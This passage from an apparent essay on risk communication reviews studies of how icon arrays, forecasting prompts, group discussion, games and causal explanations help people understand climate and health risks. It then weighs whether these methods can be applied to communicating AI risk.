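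We can't tell which kind of bias is stronger, because there is no correct answer about AI catastrophe to compare people's judgements with. The academic experts in the German study thought the destruction of humanity much more unlikely than the public did, so the public overestimates the danger by their standard, though it underestimates it by Soares's. Experts have biases too. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who doubt the danger may be more likely to choose a career in AI, which would lower the estimates of AI researchers as a group.

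Yudkowsky ended his essay by cautioning that almost any unwelcome idea will resemble some known bias, so finding a resemblance proves little. This caution applies to both sides. He advised anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error to refute the opponent's factual errors first, and asked why the psychology should matter if the opponent had made none.

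## Explanations that improve understanding

Someone who misjudges a technology because of a factual mistake may judge it better after a good explanation. An explanation would be worth using widely if it corrected the mistake for many people, and if they still understood weeks later and could apply what they had learned to a new problem. Most experiments have measured only whether the explanation corrected the mistake.

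### Pictures and numbers for chances

In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make climate forecasts easier to understand. They combined 17 earlier reviews of research on explaining risks of any kind, and 12 of the reviews were about health.

Icon arrays and bar charts generally helped. An icon array is a grid of small figures, often 100, with some coloured in to show how many people a risk affects. Like natural frequencies, it shows the whole group as well as the people affected, so readers can see what a percentage refers to. But a review on heart disease found that bar charts worked less well than telling patients their "heart age" or showing them scans. Craig and colleagues suggest this is because the scans and heart ages described the patient's own risk, while the charts described an average person's. Climate models are too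 coarse to give people a personal forecast, so explanations of climate risk may not have that advantage.

People generally understood numbers better than words alone. In one case, experts took "common" to mean 58.7 percent, while laypeople's estimates ranged from 10 to 100 percent. People misread numbers too, and their understanding of either form may depend on their numeracy, so two of the reviews recommend giving both. This is consistent with the experiments on the IPCC's terms, in which readers did best when a numerical range was printed beside the word.

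Risks are also easier to compare when they have the same denominator. Most people see at once that 2 in 10 is more than 1 in 10, but comparing 1 in 10 with 1 in 5 takes a moment's thought. The review calls this format "natural frequencies", but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage use the term for counts that already include the base rate. The review's findings on denominators are therefore little evidence of how people interpret a positive medical test.

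The review is a better guide to which formats help than to how much they help. Only one of the 17 reviews estimated the size of an effect, and it combined knowledge with anxiety and behaviour. Hardly any of the reviews covered the graphs that climate scientists use most, such as the plume plot, which shows many possible futures fanning out from the present. Asking people which format they like wouldn't show which one helps most, because they don't always understand their favourite best.

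### Remedies for accumulation

Remedies for mistakes about accumulation range from a couple of questions to a university course. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with each of four remedies.

| Remedy | Time | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting before choosing (best case) | Two short questions | 52 | 84 |
| Discussion in groups of four | 10 minutes | 41 | 75 as a group, 61 alone afterwards |
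| The World Climate game | 1.5 to 3 hours | 33 | 50 |
| A course in system dynamics | 42 hours | 27 | 64 |

The problems differed in difficulty, so the table can't rank the remedies. The evidence behind each row also differs in quality.

In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) showed people graphs of two countries that had each vaccinated 2 million of their 10 million people in 20 weeks, and asked which would reach 75 percent vaccinated first. For example, one country's total might be speeding up while the other's was levelling off. If the curves kept to the formulas used to draw them, the accelerating country would reach 75 percent just after week 31, a country with steady growth in week 75, and the one levelling off after week 281. Even so, people who had no help did about as well as if they had guessed.

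Some participants first estimated each country's total in week 25, which lay beyond the end of the graph. Others first read off the total for week 19, which was on the graph. Of the two tasks, only forecasting improved people's choices. Results were weaker in a version about music video views, where the difference between forecasting and no help just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Only 19 of 42 people placed their forecast of the accelerating country's total in the right quarter of the scale. The prompt may have worked by making people look at where the curve was heading, as working through the doublings did in the coronavirus experiment. All 66 people who justified their choice by the beginning or middle of the curves chose wrongly. But the graphs showed a total with no outflow, so the prompt doesn't address the confusion between a stock and its inflow.

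Xie and colleagues tested whether group discussion reduces that confusion. They gave people the climate stabilisation task, then had them either discuss it in an anonymous online chat or reconsider it alone. The success rate of those working alone didn't change, and 80 percent of them typed nothing in the ten minutes they had. Groups of four improved a great deal, but some members merely went along with the others. Of the 60 people in groups that gave the right answer, at least 11 chose a wrong answer when asked for their own.

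Xie and colleagues think that talking did more than spread an answer somebody already had, but their data support this only modestly. Fifteen of the 20 pairs and 15 of the 20 groups included someone who had been right at the start. After talking, the pairs gave 13 right answers and the groups gave 15, including two from groups in which nobody had been right at first. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from one member convincing the rest.

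Teaching has the strongest evidence. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) reports an experiment in which a computer randomly admitted 45 of 90 applicants to a course at an Indian technology institute. Before the course, about a fifth of each group could find the minute when the department store was fullest. Halfway through, the admitted students solved 48 percent of a set of drawing problems and the rejected applicants about 30 percent. At the end, on harder problems, the admitted students solved about 80 percent and the rejected applicants about 24 percent. The rejected applicants may have tried less hard, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Choudhary and colleagues did not test anyone again after the course ended.

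### What World Climate can and can't tell us

After each round of negotiations in the game World Climate, the computer model C-ROADS shows within about a second how the players' pledges would affect the climate. According to Rooney-Varga and colleagues, the first pledges always fall short of the 2-degree goal, and often lead to warming of about 3.3 degrees by 2100. Many players expect carbon dioxide levels to fall as soon as emissions do. When they see the levels keep rising, they ask why, and the person running the game explains that carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere like water in a bath, which keeps rising as long as more flows in than drains out.

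Giving people an explanation when they want it is a sensible way to teach, but the study had no comparison group. Players also heard a talk on climate change and answered the same questions twice, and either could have raised their scores without the game. Only 42 percent of participants gave usable answers both times.

In the study, concern rose most among people who began with the least, and fell slightly among those who began with the most. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that the second group had little room to rise. Chance could produce much the same pattern. People who happen to give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a more typical one the second time, whatever happens in between. Randomly assigning some people to wait before playing would have shown how much of the increase was due to the game.

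More encouragingly, Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, who tend to doubt climate change, learned at least as much as other players. Their share of right answers about how carbon dioxide accumulates rose from 31 to 53 percent.

### Explaining the causes

A short explanation can change what people do as well as what they answer. In Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017), in *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, 100 Australian students and 112 Americans recruited online each managed a simulated economy for 250 turns, with the goal of at least doubling its size. On each turn they set a growth target between −5 and +5 percent. Growth produced carbon dioxide, which slowly warmed the planet, and warming damaged the economy. The economy changed each turn by

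ΔE = R − αTE,

where R is the target, T the warming, E the size of the economy and α a constant. Once αTE is larger than the highest target allowed, the economy shrinks whatever the player does. Warming lags behind emissions, so a player can pass the point of no return while everything still looks fine.

Before playing, half the players read an explanation of how economic growth, carbon dioxide and warming affect one another. They set lower growth targets and their economies grew steadily, while the other players' economies boomed and then slumped. The best strategy was a target of about 2.25 percent for most of the game, and the players who had read the explanation came close to it on average. An explanation also helped when the same equations described a population of bacteria, so opinions about the climate can't account for the result.

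However, the text the informed players read also described it as "advisable to keep CO2 concentration from escalating too high", and players could have followed that advice without understanding the causes. Sewell and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, and suggest testing a group that is told only to aim low. The benefit was also smaller outside the university. Whether players had read the explanation accounted for 14 to 42 percent of the variation in how well students met the goal, depending on the story, but only 7 to 9 percent among the Americans.

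### Learning that carries over

None of these experiments shows whether people would recognise accumulation in an unfamiliar setting months later. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* describes the usual obstacle, which psychologists call inert knowledge. People learn a method but don't notice that it applies to a new problem, though they can often solve the problem once somebody points out the resemblance. Kumar and Dutt do report that knowing the structure of a problem in a climate simulator helped people make fewer mistakes on the stabilisation task that followed, even when that task was structured differently. But a resident who understands the bath example may still not think of it when she reads about hidden flaws in hospital software, unless the writer mentions it.

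The most ambitious attempt at transfer taught emergence as a general category. If people misunderstand diffusion because they lack the category of emergent process, then teaching it once should help them understand everything that belongs to it. Chi, in *Learning about Emergence and Heat Transfer*, reports a 2005 trial that randomly assigned 41 eighth- and ninth-grade pupils to two groups. About half studied a general lesson that contrasted direct processes with emergent ones. One example compared geese flying in a V with aeroplanes in the same formation, whose lead pilot tells the others where to go. The other pupils read about the nature of science. Both groups then studied diffusion, followed by an identical lesson on how heat spreads.

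The trained pupils learned more about diffusion than the others, though both groups gained a lot (effect sizes of 1.6 and 1.4). Only the trained pupils improved significantly on heat, but their gain was not significantly larger than the other group's. Chi attributes this to the pupils' poor knowledge of energy. Even the diffusion result is hard to attribute to the general lesson, because the trained pupils also answered questions linking the diffusion simulation to emergence, and those questions may have caused the extra learning.

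A later version of the training did no better at transfer. VanBibber, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Student Learning of Emergent Science Processes Using the PAIR-C Framework*, found a benefit for diffusion but none for osmosis, natural selection or the formation of new species. The osmosis result is the strongest evidence against transfer, because osmosis is the diffusion of water through a membrane, so a pupil who had grasped the general idea should have found it easy. The comparison group had only 17 students, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, there is little reason so far to expect a lesson on geese and traffic jams to help people judge a network of AI agents.

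### Understanding, concern and action

Someone who explains a risk may want people to understand it, worry about it or do something about it. These aims are easy to confuse because a successful campaign can seem to achieve all three at once. After playing World Climate, people on average understood more, felt more urgency and expressed a stronger intention to act, but those who learned most about accumulation were not the ones whose urgency and intention rose most. Intention rose with hope, but gains in hope were not linked to gains in knowledge. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later acted.

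Better understanding can also justify less concern. Suppose a resident believes that solvent in the reservoir will kill hundreds of people, and an accurate leaflet convinces her that it will probably kill one. She now worries less, so a council that judged the leaflet by how worried its readers were would wrongly call it a failure. Similarly, in the test of messages about AI, people were asked what they found compelling. The results could help someone run a campaign, but they don't show which message left people with the most accurate beliefs.

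People can also act more carefully without becoming more concerned. The players who managed bacteria had no reason to worry about them, yet those who read the explanation set more cautious targets. They already had a goal, and they learned from the explanation how to reach it. A voter who doesn't care about a hazard has no such goal, so explaining its causes to her may have no effect.

### Asking people as well as telling them

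Experts who only inform the public have to guess what people misunderstand. One alternative, the mental models approach, starts with interviews about how people think a hazard works. The experts then write an explanation that addresses the gaps and mistakes they found, and test it on its intended audience. A review covered by Craig and colleagues found that the approach significantly improved people's knowledge. Another review found that Indigenous communities were more likely to understand warnings about environmental health if they had helped to develop them.

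Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population, give them several days to hear and question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Members' questions let experts find and correct misunderstandings, which a leaflet can't do. For example, a member may think that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe means that 1 expert in 20 expects one. If she says so, an expert can correct her. She can also ask how experts made the estimate and what would change it, which gives her better grounds for trusting or distrusting it.

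Consulting the public also lets officials learn things they can't work out for themselves. An engineer can estimate how many deaths a filter would prevent, but can't tell from that whether residents object more to a death caused by a company's solvent than to one caused by natural radon. If officials ask residents only after choosing a policy, they may spend months explaining safety figures to people who object for other reasons.

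The experiment with groups of four supports only part of this case. Its task had one correct answer that a member could prove to the others, whereas nobody can prove how much weight a rare catastrophe deserves compared with the same number of deaths spread over many years. On such a question, the most confident speaker may prevail. The choice of experts also matters, as it did at Harvard, where one speaker argued that there was a danger and no other speaker argued against it. An assembly of 100 people also does nothing to inform everyone else unless they are willing to trust its conclusions.

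### From climate to AI

None of the studies described here tested icon arrays, forecasting prompts, causal explanations, role-play or emergence training on AI risk. The studies on AI tested headlines, campaign messages and an evening's talk, and mostly measured worry, agreement or appeal. The proposal to use the other methods for AI is therefore based on analogy with health and climate.

The analogy is weakest for forecasts of catastrophe. C-ROADS closely reproduces the climate record since 1850 and the projections of much larger models up to 2100, so when it shows that a pledge is too small, players learn something about the real atmosphere. Climate science also has large uncertainties, especially about local effects, but players can vary the uncertain assumptions and see how much the results change.

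A similar game about AI would need a formula for how much a treaty limiting computing power, for example, reduces the chance of disaster. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to test the formula against and no agreed model to take it from. Suppose one designer puts the risk without a treaty at 50 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, and both assume that a treaty halves it. The treaty would remove 25 percentage points of risk in the first game and half a point in the second, so players would mostly be learning the designer's opinion. It would be more honest to let players choose the starting risk and show them how far their conclusions depend on it.

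Causal explanations have the same problem. The explanation in the economy game was certain to be true because the researchers had written the game's equations. AI experts disagree about the causes, including whether advanced systems would seek power at all, so a clear account of one side's view could make readers more confident without making them better informed.

Icon arrays might mislead readers about the risk of extinction. A grid with 5 of 100 figures coloured in suits a disease that affects 5 people in 100. In a grid showing a 5 percent chance of extinction, each figure would have to stand for a possible future in which everyone lives or everyone dies, and readers could easily mistake the figures for people.

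The methods are better suited to effects of AI that can be counted. If a hiring program wrongly rejected 12 of every 100 qualified women and 6 of every 100 qualified men, two icon arrays would make the difference easy to see. Forecasting prompts and doubling times could help people follow the growth of METR's time horizons, and later measurements would show whose forecasts were right. But a time horizon measures what AI can do, so even a correct forecast of it would not show how much harm will follow.
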